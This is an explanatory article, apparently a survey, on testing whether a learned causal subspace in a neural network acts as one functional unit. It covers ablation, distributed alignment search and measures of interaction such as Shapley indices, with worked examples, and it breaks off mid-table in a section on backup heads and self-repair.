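# Testing whether a learned causal subspace in a neural network acts as one functional unit

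## Subspaces, ablations and what "one functional unit" could mean

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, which pass long lists of numbers from one to the next. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers do. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which an experimenter changes some of the numbers while the network is running and measures how the output changes. If the output changes as a hypothesis predicted, this supports the hypothesis.

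It is difficult to know which numbers in a network's internal state to change, so several current methods use a training procedure to choose. The procedure searches for a small subspace whose replacement or removal changes the output in a predicted way. The result is called a learned causal subspace, and it may have one dimension or several dozen. A successful intervention on the whole subspace does not show whether its dimensions do one job together or several separate jobs.

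### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector h of D numbers, called the activation (or state). D is 896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses as its running example.

One could study the entries of h one neuron at a time, but a single neuron often contributes to several functions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe vision and language models in which subspaces have a clear division of labour but neurons do not. This is why directions are of interest. A direction is a vector v of length one in the D-dimensional space of activations. The activation's coordinate along v is the number vᵀh, found by multiplying the matching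 entries of v and h and adding up the products. A neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else.

The linear combinations of k mutually perpendicular directions v_1, …, v_k form a k-dimensional subspace. If V is the matrix whose columns are these directions, then VVᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace, called its projection. It equals the sum of v_i v_iᵀh over all k directions. The remainder, h − VVᵀh, is perpendicular to the subspace.

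The k directions form one of infinitely many bases of the subspace. Similarly, two perpendicular arrows drawn on a table top can be turned together by any angle and still span the same surface. Turning the basis means replacing V with VR, where R is a k × k orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). Since RRᵀ is the identity, (VR)(VR)ᵀ = VVᵀ, so the projection is unchanged.

### Ablation

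To ablate a direction is to overwrite the activation's coordinate along it with a fixed reference value, so that whatever the coordinate had to do with the current input is gone. For a subset S of the k basis directions, and a reference activation μ, the ablated state is

h_S = h − Σ_{i∈S} v_i v_iᵀ (h − μ)

The formula takes the difference between the activation and the reference μ, and subtracts the part that lies in S from the activation. The result has the same coordinates as μ within S for every input, and its coordinates perpendicular to S are unchanged.

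*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) applies this formula to AlexNet, an image classifier, shown pictures of black and white dots. The experimenters found two directions that track the proportion of white dots, set the coordinates along both to their mean, and measured how much worse a linear classifier became at judging the total number of dots, without retraining it. The ablation added 1.97 dots to the classifier's average error of 1.27. They also ablated randomly chosen subspaces of the same dimension. Any such measurement needs this control, because deleting directions can do harm whatever information they carry. In most of the tests in *Refit the Probe* (2026), ablating random subspaces barely harmed the model's performance, but on one task, where the ablation removed 256 directions, a third of the layer, the random control alone removed about 42 per cent of the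 model's above-chance accuracy.

Three choices of the reference value μ are common. Zero ablation sets μ to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) zeroed the component along one direction at all 80 layers of a language model, since later layers can otherwise write it back in. The unwanted behaviour fell from 21 of 50 test items to 9, compared with 19 after ablating a random direction. However, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the network, and a value that rarely occurs in normal operation can disrupt later layers that had no part in the task.

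Mean ablation sets μ to the average activation over a set of inputs. This is gentler because it keeps what those inputs have in common and removes only what varies between them, but the experimenter has to choose the set. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, often one drawn at random. Each overwritten coordinate then takes a value that actually occurs in the network, but the result depends on the draw, so experimenters average over many draws.

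The choice of ablation method matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of the units most responsive to grammar in seven language models. The performance losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five of the models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Most of this difference arises because mean ablation replaces an activation with its mean, which makes it nearly the same as zero ablation when the mean is close to zero. The means are close to zero in those five models, but often far from zero in GPT-2.

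The choice of reference value can matter more when keeping a set of components than when removing it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed a set of important components and found results within seven percentage points of each other under all three reference values. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the model's prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. Those experiments ablated whole components rather than learned directions, but the same choice arises when ablating most of a subspace and keeping a little of it.

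### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

Ablation shows whether the network depends on something. An interchange intervention asks for more. The network runs on two inputs, a base and a source, and part of the base activation h_b takes on the value it has in the source activation h_s. For a subspace with basis V, the edited state is

h_b + VVᵀ(h_s − h_b)

and the network then finishes its run on the base input from this hybrid state. The operation is close kin to ablation: put h_s in place of μ in the ablation formula, let S contain all k directions, and the two formulas coincide. The difference is in the experimenter's prediction. A resampled value is there to destroy information, whereas the source in an interchange carries particular information that should push the output to a particular new answer. If the subspace is the entire activation space, the edit copies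 the whole state, which is called whole-state patching and involves no learning.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for learning V. DAS starts from a causal model, a small explicit algorithm that the network may be following. The paper's main example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for whether the right pair matches, then compares the two. DAS looks for the left-pair variable inside a trained network as follows.

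1. Run the network on a base and a source input and record h_b and h_s at the chosen layer and position.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix Q. This rotates them, so that each entry of the result is a coordinate along one of D new perpendicular directions.
3. In the rotated base state, overwrite k chosen coordinates with those of the source.
4. Rotate back and let the network finish.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model. With base (A, B, C, C) and source (D, D, E, F), the left-pair variable changes from False to True, the right pair still matches, and the answer should flip to True.
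6. Compute a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the answer that the causal model produced. Adjust Q by gradient descent to reduce it, over many pairs of inputs, and leave the network's own weights alone.

The score for the finished subspace is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the causal model's. Preferably, the swaps use pairs held out from training. On the matching task, Geiger and colleagues reached 100 per cent in the best settings. The best alignment they found by brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

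A toy network from the same paper shows why the rotation helps. The network computes "P and Q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input pair by 20 degrees, and the network outputs True if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The hidden values are about −0.34 and 0.94 for the base (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source (1, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from source to base should change P to 1 and so give True, but 0.60 + 0.94 is 1.54, so the network outputs False. Undoing the rotation first makes the two coordinates P and Q. Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to 0.60 and 1.28, and their sum of 1.88 gives True.

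In practice, the full Q is unnecessary. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains only the k directions that span the subspace, and the user sets k. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, compared k = 16, 22 and 32. Boundless DAS, a variant of DAS, also learns k.

Both ablations and interchanges need an output measure, a number that expresses the size of the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz use the difference between the network's raw scores (logits) for the source's answer and the base's answer. Other studies report a probability, a loss or an accuracy. Interchange intervention accuracy applies a threshold. A swap that moves the logit difference from −4 to −1 counts as a failure because the old answer still wins, while one that moves it from −0.1 to 0.1 counts as a full success. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat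 these measures as alternatives within one theory and let the choice depend on the situation.

### What DAS does not determine

The individual directions enter the interchange formula only through the product VVᵀ, which is the same for every basis of the subspace. The edited state, the output and the loss are therefore the same too. Gradient descent on this loss can favor one subspace over another, but not one basis over another for the same subspace. *Prior Directions* (2026) states the same property for its own subspace edits, which don't change if the basis is rotated, reordered or has its signs flipped.

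The v_1, …, v_k that DAS returns are therefore one arbitrary basis for the subspace among infinitely many. *Beyond the Readout* starts training from a randomly drawn basis, so two runs could find exactly the same subspace and report quite different directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* used to obtain its subspaces, ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, so its top direction is defined as the one with the most variation. With DAS, ablating the entire subspace is a well-defined experiment whatever the basis, but ablating v_1 alone tests a direction that depends on which basis training returned.

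### The basic experiment

Once a basis is chosen, the natural way to examine a subspace is to ablate its basis directions in every combination, which gives 2^k conditions for k directions. Two directions give four conditions: neither ablated, only v_1 ablated, only v_2 ablated, and both ablated. Each condition uses the same test inputs and yields one average value of the output measure. A direction's single effect is the drop from the intact value when only that direction is ablated, and the joint effect of several directions is the drop when they are ablated together. Comparing the joint effect with the single effects shows whether the directions interact.

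The full design is practical only for a handful of directions. It needs 65,536 conditions for 16 directions, about 4.2 million for 22, and about 4.3 billion for 32. For subspaces of the sizes in *Beyond the Readout*, an experimenter would have to sample the combinations or put the directions into a few groups, and the choice of groups can also affect the answer.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) use nearly this design in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. They studied how models choose a pronoun for a person mentioned earlier in a text, and used Boundless DAS to look for three mechanisms: recalling the pronoun that the text gave the person, repeating the most recent pronoun, and falling back on the stereotype for the person's occupation. They then fitted a statistical mixture of all three to the models' choices and refitted it without each mechanism and without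 each pair, which covers seven of the eight conditions for k = 3. However, they removed the mechanisms only from the mixture and left the network intact, so the comparison measures how well the mixture describes the models' choices without a mechanism, rather than how the network would behave without it.

### Three meanings of "one functional unit"

People who call a subspace a single unit can mean at least three different things by it.

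Calling a subspace one functional unit may mean that its parts interact when ablated. Removing any one direction might raise the loss only slightly, while removing all of them raises it by far more than the sum of the separate increases. The subspace can then look like a single unit, because no direction seems to have much effect alone. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found this pattern in a small component of a language model. Ablating single units changed the next-token predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), but ablating a block of units raised the loss by more than the sum of their individual effects. The paper attributes this to redundancy, with many units carrying the same feature.

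Causal models give "one unit" a different meaning. A subspace is one unit if, as a whole, it carries one variable of an algorithm, such as "the left pair matches", so that swapping the subspace's value has the same effect on the network as setting the variable has on the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well these effects match, regardless of how each of the k directions contributes.

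"One unit" could also mean that the subspace cannot be split. One can test this statistically, by looking for a basis in which one group of coordinates varies across inputs independently of the rest, or functionally, by looking for a part whose removal or replacement affects one ability but not another. Saha and colleagues report functional separations between larger subspaces, for content and style in vision models and for syntax and semantics in language models, even though the subspaces draw on overlapping sets of neurons.

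A subspace can be one unit in one of these senses but not in another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspaces they had already learned, to see whether each would split into representations of the separate inputs. The left-pair subspace did not split, as the attempt to find the first object's identity in it scored at chance. They ran the same test on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. In that model, DAS had found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" (as "dog" entails "mammal") with perfect accuracy in the interchange test. The second rotation nevertheless split this subspace into one representation of the first word and one of the second.

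The question matters in practice because people may want to describe, monitor or edit the subspace as a single thing. Someone who labels the subspace in the sentence task "entailment" would conclude that the network has already worked out the relation at that layer, when it holds the two words from which the relation follows. A monitor that reduces a subspace to one reading could miss a redundant part that continues to perform the same function after the tracked part becomes inactive.

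Editing raises the problem most directly, because some existing methods write to a whole subspace at once. *ReFT* (2024) adapts a language model to new tasks by replacing the source's values in the interchange formula with learned ones. It trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method. If someone edits a subspace this way to change one behaviour, and the subspace also contains a separable part that does something else, the edit will change both.

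## Measures of interaction between ablated directions

Let D(S) be the fall in the average output measure after ablating a subset S of a subspace's k basis directions, with D(∅) = 0. If the output measure is a loss, which ablation usually increases, D(S) is the rise instead, so a positive D always means damage.

Every measure of interaction is a way of combining the 2^k values of D. Two measures can disagree about whether the same subspace shows any interaction at all, so it helps to run them on one example. Take three directions whose ablation lowers a logit difference by these (invented) amounts, where D(12) is short for D({1, 2}):

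- D(1) = 0.5, D(2) = 0.5, D(3) = 1.0
- D(12) = 2.5, D(13) = 1.5, D(23) = 1.5
- D(123) = 4.5

### The joint effect against the sum

The joint-minus-sum difference is D(123) − D(1) − D(2) − D(3) = 4.5 − 2.0 = 2.5. The joint-to-sum ratio is D(123) / (D(1) + D(2) + D(3)) = 4.5 / 2.0 = 2.25. If the directions are additive, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. The difference is in the units of the output measure. The ratio has no units, which makes it appealing for comparisons between models or tasks.

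*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses the ratio to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The ablated components were attention heads, which move information between token positions. For a group of ten top-ranked heads, the ratio was 0.963, close to additive, for one form of sycophancy and between 1.27 and 1.48 for two others.

You cannot tell from either number which parts interact. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, a model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads do much to produce the right name, and eight backup heads can take over if those three fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far ablation lowers the margin between the two names. Ablating the three name movers together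 lowered it by 0.28, against a sum of 0.30 for their single effects. For the eight backups, the joint effect was 0.30, against a sum of 0.37. For all eleven heads, it was 1.30, against a sum of 0.67. So each group is slightly sub-additive internally, and the overall ratio of 1.9 comes entirely from the interaction between the groups, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

### Pairwise interactions and the decomposition into all orders

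The pairwise interaction applies the same subtraction to two directions at a time:

I(ij) = D(ij) − D(i) − D(j)

In the example, I(12) is 1.5, while I(13) and I(23) are both 0. The single effects and pairwise interactions predict a joint effect of 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5 for all three directions. The measured effect is 4.5, and the difference of 1.0 is the three-way interaction.

The same procedure works for sets of any size. Each set's interaction is whatever is left of its joint effect after subtracting the single effects and interactions of all the smaller sets inside it. Written out, this gives an alternating sum (inclusion-exclusion, also called the Möbius transform):

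I(T) = Σ_{R⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|R|} D(R)

For a single direction, I(i) is just D(i). Adding everything back up recovers the joint effect exactly:

D(S) = Σ_{i∈S} D(i) + Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≥2} I(T)

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove this identity, in slightly different notation, as Theorem 4.1 of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Their theorem is for network components whose activations come from a second, "corrupted" prompt. Gong and colleagues derive the same identity for the whole vector of logits rather than one number.

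| Directions ablated | Effect D | Sum of terms from smaller sets | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 3 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1, 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

One pair accounts for 1.5 of the total interaction of 2.5, and the remaining 1.0 appears only when all three directions are ablated. The ratio of 2.25 would be the same for a much more evenly connected subspace, in which each pair had an interaction of 0.83 and there was no three-way term.

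The decomposition is an identity with as many terms as there are measurements, so it holds for any network and any set of directions. It describes the subspace more simply than the list of measurements does only if a few terms are large and the rest are negligible.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply the theorem to IOI by treating the 26 heads of the known circuit as one part and the other 118 heads as another. Ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other heads lowers it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 heads lowers it by 3.68, which is less than ablating the circuit alone. The interaction is therefore about −2.52.

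The effect of a single ablation already includes an interaction between the ablated part and everything left intact. For example, one name mover head adds 2.575 to the logit difference when it alone has its normal value and the rest of the run uses the corrupted prompt, but ablating it in a normal run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Each D(i) in the formulas is an effect measured in one context, and a direction with a small D(i) there can have a large effect in another.

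Interaction terms of opposite sign can also cancel. Suppose three directions have single effects of 1.0 each, and D(12) = 3.0, D(13) = 1.0, D(23) = 2.0 and D(123) = 3.0. Then I(12) is +1.0, I(13) is −1.0 and the other interactions are zero. Directions 1 and 2 together do 50% more damage than the sum of their separate effects, while 1 and 3 together do no more than either alone. The joint effect of all three still equals the sum of the single effects, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1, and reporting only these two values would make the directions look additive. Summing the absolute values of the interactions, which gives 2.0 here, is a simple way to avoid this mistake.

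### Shapley indices

The pairwise interaction I(ij) is measured with all other directions intact. It may be different once some of them are gone. The interaction of i and j after ablating a further set T is

δ_ij D(T) = D(T ∪ {i, j}) − D(T ∪ {i}) − D(T ∪ {j}) + D(T)

In the main example, directions 1 and 2 have an interaction of 1.5 while direction 3 is intact, and 4.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 after ablating direction 3. With many directions there are many such contexts, and one may want a single number per pair that covers them all. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes the main candidates as weighted averages of the pair's interactions over all the sets T. The candidates differ in their weights and come from cooperative game theory, where the aim is to measure how much each player contributes to what a team earns.

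The Shapley interaction index is

SII(ij) = Σ_T [t! (k − t − 2)! / (k − 1)!] · δ_ij D(T)

where T runs over all sets that contain neither i nor j, and t is the size of T. The weights have a simple interpretation. Glue i and j together, put all the items in a random order, and measure the interaction with everything that comes before the glued pair already ablated. The index is the average over orders. With three directions, the third one comes before the pair half the time, so the index for directions 1 and 2 is the plain average of 1.5 and 2.5, or 2.0. For each of the other two pairs it is the average of 0 and 1.0, or 0.5.

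Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that these indices do not add up to the total effect, and show that this can exaggerate interactions or give them a misleading sign. Their alternative, stated here for an analysis that stops at pairs, leaves the single effects as they are and sets

STI(ij) = (2/k) · Σ_T δ_ij D(T) / C(k − 1, t)

where C(k − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from k − 1. Here i and j stay separate in the random order, and the context consists of the directions that come before both of them. Direction 3 precedes both 1 and 2 in a third of all orders, so their index is ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 2.5 = 1.83.

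| Pair | Pairwise interaction | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.83 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects by 2.5. Only the Shapley-Taylor column adds up to 2.5, because the Shapley-Taylor index gives each of the three pairs a third of the three-way term. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of that term, so its column counts the term one and a half times.

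Both indices are also positive for direction 3 paired with direction 1 and with direction 2, although direction 3 interacts with neither of them as a pair. A reader who saw only the indices could wrongly conclude that all three pairs interact. The indices are useful for ranking pairs in a large set, but the terms I(T) are better for identifying which groups of directions interact in a small subspace.

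### Leave-one-out effects and cumulative curves

Some measures need far fewer runs. The leave-one-out effect of a direction is the part of the joint effect that disappears when the experimenter leaves that direction out of the ablation:

L(i) = D(N) − D(N without i)

where N is the full set. In the example, L(1) and L(2) are 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.0, and L(3) is 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.0. Whereas D(i) is the cost of losing direction i first, L(i) is the cost of losing it last. Gong and colleagues prove that the cost of removing a part after others equals its single effect plus every interaction, of any order, that links it to them. For direction 1 this gives 0.5 + 1.5 + 0 + 1.0 = 3.0, as it should.

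L(i) − D(i) is therefore the total interaction involving direction i, and computing it for all k directions takes only 2k + 2 runs, or 66 for a 32-dimensional subspace. However, positive and negative terms can cancel in this total. In the "false additive" case above, L(1) and D(1) are both 1.0, although direction 1 takes part in both interactions. The interactions do show up in the values for directions 2 and 3, where L(2) is 2.0 and L(3) is 0.

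A similar comparison works well for finding backups. Gong and colleagues scored every other head in GPT-2 small by how much its ablation effect grew after removing the three primary name movers. This score ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best score computed from the intact model. An ablation's effect can also change sign depending on what has already been removed. Removing the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed.

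A cumulative ablation curve plots the total damage, or the remaining performance, as each direction is added to the ablated set. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) zeroed more and more units of image classifiers and plotted accuracy against the number removed. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues summarised each curve by the area under it, and repeated the removal in ten random orders.

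The repetition was necessary because the curve's shape depends on the order of removal. Removing directions 1, 2 and 3 of the example in that order gives damage of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Starting with direction 3, then 1, then 2, gives 1.0, 1.5 and 4.5. On the second curve, direction 2 appears to cause two thirds of the damage, but only because it was removed last. Averaging the damage each direction adds over all six orders gives its Shapley value, which is 1.58 for each of directions 1 and 2 and 1.33 for direction 3. These values add up to 4.5, but they no longer show which directions interact.

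Many studies ablate directions in only one order, starting with the one ranked most important. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) did this with directions connected to a Llama model's refusals. The intact model refused 97 per cent of the time. After the top 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 directions were ablated, it refused 85, 80, 92, 66, 10 and 3 per cent of the time respectively. Ablating random sets of the same sizes never brought refusals below 87 per cent. Directions 11 to 20 may matter only once the first ten are gone, so the drop from 66 to 10 per cent does not show that they matter most. The rise from 80 to 92 per cent could not happen if ablating each direction reduced refusals and these effects simply added up. This rise is less certain than the drop, because its 95 per cent intervals, 71 to 87 and 85 to 96, overlap slightly.

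### Unstable ratios

The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects becomes unreliable when that sum is close to zero. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tracked eight attention heads during training. At step 32,000, ablating all eight lowered the output measure by 2.80, while the single effects summed to 0.078, giving a ratio of 36. Some of the single effects were negative, and summing their absolute values instead gives 0.462 and a ratio of 6. Both ratios indicate a strong interaction, but most of the gap between them comes from cancellation among the single effects. The difference between the joint effect and the sum was 2.72, and a small change in the single effects would barely alter it. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the sum was 1.33.

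The joint-to-sum ratio is most misleading when it is used to compare models. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, ablated attention heads and selected neurons, separately and together, in six medical language models. They divided the joint-minus-sum difference by the sum, which gives the joint-to-sum ratio minus one. The largest value, 0.678, came from a difference of 0.122 over a sum of 0.180. Another model had a value of −0.237, from a difference of −1.806 over a sum of 7.628. Its value was smaller in magnitude, but its interaction was about fifteen times larger. Shreyas and colleagues warn against comparing the two values and rely on the raw difference, but they measured each model only once and report no estimate of the variation.

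If the sum is negative, the ratio can make a super-additive interaction look sub-additive. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) measured the interaction between the primary name movers of the IOI circuit and two "negative" name movers, which suppress names that other heads have copied. Ablating the primary heads lowered the margin for the right name by about 0.304, ablating the negative heads raised it by 2.270, and ablating both raised it by 0.136. Counting drops in the margin as positive, the difference is −0.136 − (0.304 − 2.270) = 1.83, a large super-additive interaction. The ratio is −0.136 / −1.966, or about 0.07, which the usual rule would classify as strongly sub-additive.

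Ratios can still be useful. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by the ratio of their effect after removing the primary heads to their effect before, and this identified the backups at least as well as the difference did. They kept the difference as their default, partly because the ratio can require dividing by near-zero effects. For describing a subspace, the sensible choice is to report the difference together with the single effects, from which readers can calculate the ratio.

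### Averages, signs and intervals

Because D is an average over inputs, interactions of opposite sign on different inputs can cancel. If two directions have an interaction of +2 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half, I(12) is zero and the two directions look additive, although they are not additive on any input. Erramilli notes more generally that an average over diverse prompts can blend several mechanisms and describe none of them accurately. The experimenter already has the output for each input in each condition, and so can compute the interaction for each input without further runs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did a similar check for their circuit and found that ablating all heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so the average was typical of most prompt pairs but not of the other 140.

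The sign of an interaction can also differ between papers. Attribution research, which divides a model's output among its input features, usually measures the output when a set of features is kept and the rest are removed. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses this definition, for example. With two directions, switching from "removed" to "kept" exactly reverses the sign of their interaction. With more directions, the context changes too, because the other directions are now absent by default. When the three-direction example is analysed by what is kept, the single effects are 3.0, 3.0 and 2.0 (the leave-one-out effects), the pairwise interactions are −2.5, −1.0 and −1.0, and the three-way term is +1.0. These come from the same eight measurements and add up to the same 4.5.

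Even when two papers agree on the sign, they may name it differently. Shreyas and colleagues interpret a negative difference as redundancy because the two parts overlap. Gong and colleagues call their eleven name movers redundant based on a ratio of 1.9. Both kinds of redundancy are possible, so it is safer to report "super-additive" or "sub-additive" and argue for a mechanism separately.

An interaction also needs a confidence interval that reflects the choice of inputs. Repeating the same zero or mean ablation on the same inputs gives essentially the same number, so it does not show how the result would vary with other inputs. The standard solution is a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the inputs with replacement and recomputes the interaction. Each resampled input should keep its results from all conditions, because some inputs have a large logit difference in every condition, and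 this shared variation cancels in the subtraction only if the conditions stay paired.

Inputs built from the same template are not independent either. Erramilli resampled both the four sentence frames and the 128 pairs of names. The 95 per cent interval was 1.57 to 2.08 for the interaction between the primary and negative heads, and 0.22 to 0.44 for the three-way term among the primary, backup and negative groups, which was estimated at 0.32. Higher-order terms are harder to estimate precisely because they combine more measurements. If the errors were independent and equal in size, a four-way interaction, which combines 16 averages, would have four times the standard error of a single average, and a ten-way interaction would have 32 times that of a single average.

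### Estimating interactions without every combination

Even in a large subspace, it is manageable to ablate only single directions and pairs. For 32 directions this takes 529 runs, including the intact one. One more run with everything ablated shows how much of the joint effect the pairs leave unexplained. If that remainder is large, one can follow the suggestion of Dhamdhere and colleagues and estimate their index from a random sample of orderings instead of all of them.

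The other remedy is to fit a simple model to a sample of the conditions. The experimenter ablates a few hundred random subsets of the directions and fits a formula with one coefficient per direction, and perhaps one per pair. The experimenter then checks whether the formula predicts the effect of ablating subsets left out of the fit. If adding the pair terms clearly improves those predictions, interactions between directions matter for the tested subsets.

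The primary, backup and negative groups in the IOI circuit contain 13 heads in total, which makes 8,192 possible subsets. Erramilli's subset-prediction study measured 240 of them on 256 pairs of names, using mean ablation and one prompt template. The baseline was an additive model based on how many heads were missing from each group. It could represent losing four backup heads as having more than twice the effect of losing two, but it couldn't make that effect depend on the other groups. Its predictions for unseen subsets were off by 0.386 on average.

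| Model | Average error | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| + primary × backup | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| + primary × negative | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| + backup × negative | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| + all three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

The primary × negative interaction thus accounts for nearly all of the reduction in error from the interaction terms. Bootstrapping over prompts gave an interval of 0.120 to 0.134 for the reduction from this term. The interval for the backup × negative term included zero.

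The gain from primary × backup is small, although ablating both groups completely gives a large interaction (1.869 for the two together, against 0.463 and 0.350 separately). That interaction shows up mainly when most of both groups are ablated, and few of the sampled subsets come close to this, even though the design deliberately included extra subsets with at least two primary heads missing. A fitted interaction therefore depends on which subsets the experimenter sampled. An experimenter who wants to know the effect of ablating an entire subspace should include that condition and the ones near it.

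Fitting can require far fewer measurements than testing every pair when few interactions are present. Erramilli also built an artificial system with 64 components and 2,080 possible single and pairwise terms, only four of which were real. Between 64 and 72 measurements, each changing several components at once, were enough to find the real terms and predict the effects of new interventions well. Testing the pairs one by one would have taken 2,016 measurements. The saving depends on this sparsity, and nobody knows in advance whether a learned subspace is sparse in the same way. Whether it is can also depend on the basis and the output scale.

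Fitted models introduce errors of their own. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) fits a compact model and computes Shapley indices from it exactly, without enumerating every subset. If the fitted model's error is at most ε on every subset, the resulting error is at most 2ε for a Shapley value, 4ε for a pairwise index, and 2^k ε for a k-way index. An approximation that is good enough for single effects may therefore be too inaccurate for high-order interactions.

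Adding interaction terms does not always measurably improve an additive model. Erramilli shifted Qwen2.5-7B's activations along different combinations of eight directions, one at each of eight layers, and measured the model's tendency to refuse. An additive model explained 98.29 per cent of the variance on unseen combinations and prompts. Adding all 28 pairwise products raised this to 98.35 per cent and left the average error practically unchanged. The interval for the improvement in error was −3.6 to 5.7 per cent, so there was no evidence that the interactions helped, but a small benefit remains possible.

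## The view that interaction under ablation reveals a unit

On this view, a subspace is one unit if ablating all its directions together has a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. If the joint effect equals that sum, the subspace is a bundle of separate contributions.

### The case for the view

Suppose that ablating any one of eight directions lowers a logit difference by 0.05, but ablating all eight together lowers it by 3. Judged by their individual effects, the directions would hardly seem to matter. Nobody could predict the drop of 3 from those effects, and someone who wanted to remove the behaviour would have no reason to start with these directions. The large effect belongs to the set, so describing each direction separately leaves out the most important fact about them.

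Additive effects support the opposite conclusion, that the subspace is not one unit. If the damage from ablating any subset of directions equals the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone, then ablating a direction does the same damage whichever others are already gone. One can then describe each direction without mentioning the rest, and the descriptions together predict the result of every ablation.

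Measuring an interaction also has a practical advantage over an interchange test, which needs a causal model and therefore a prior hypothesis about what the subspace computes. Measuring an interaction takes only an output measure and a set of directions, so it could reveal a unit whose function nobody has guessed.

The most direct evidence would come from ablating single directions and their combinations inside one learned subspace. Llama's refusal directions were ablated in only one order, and Erramilli's eight directions were each at a different layer, so neither experiment quite does this. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that the effect grew with the number of refusal-related directions, though with diminishing returns, and interpreted this growth as evidence of distinct mechanisms. Most measurements of interaction concern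 other parts of a network, such as attention heads, MLP layers (which process each token's activation separately) or learned features, so they apply to subspaces only by analogy.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-studied example is the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. Ablating its three primary name mover heads and their eight backups together lowers the margin for the correct name by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues found that ablating a random set of the same size had a roughly additive effect, so removing that many heads does not by itself produce such an interaction. The group totals imply that removing the primary heads lowers the margin by 0.28 when the backups are intact and by 1.00 when the backups have been removed.

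The difference arises from self-repair, in which other parts of a network change their output after an ablation and make up for some of the loss. Gong and colleagues tracked self-repair through each head's direct contribution to the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. This contribution excludes the head's influence on later heads.

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact model | After removing the primaries |
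|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

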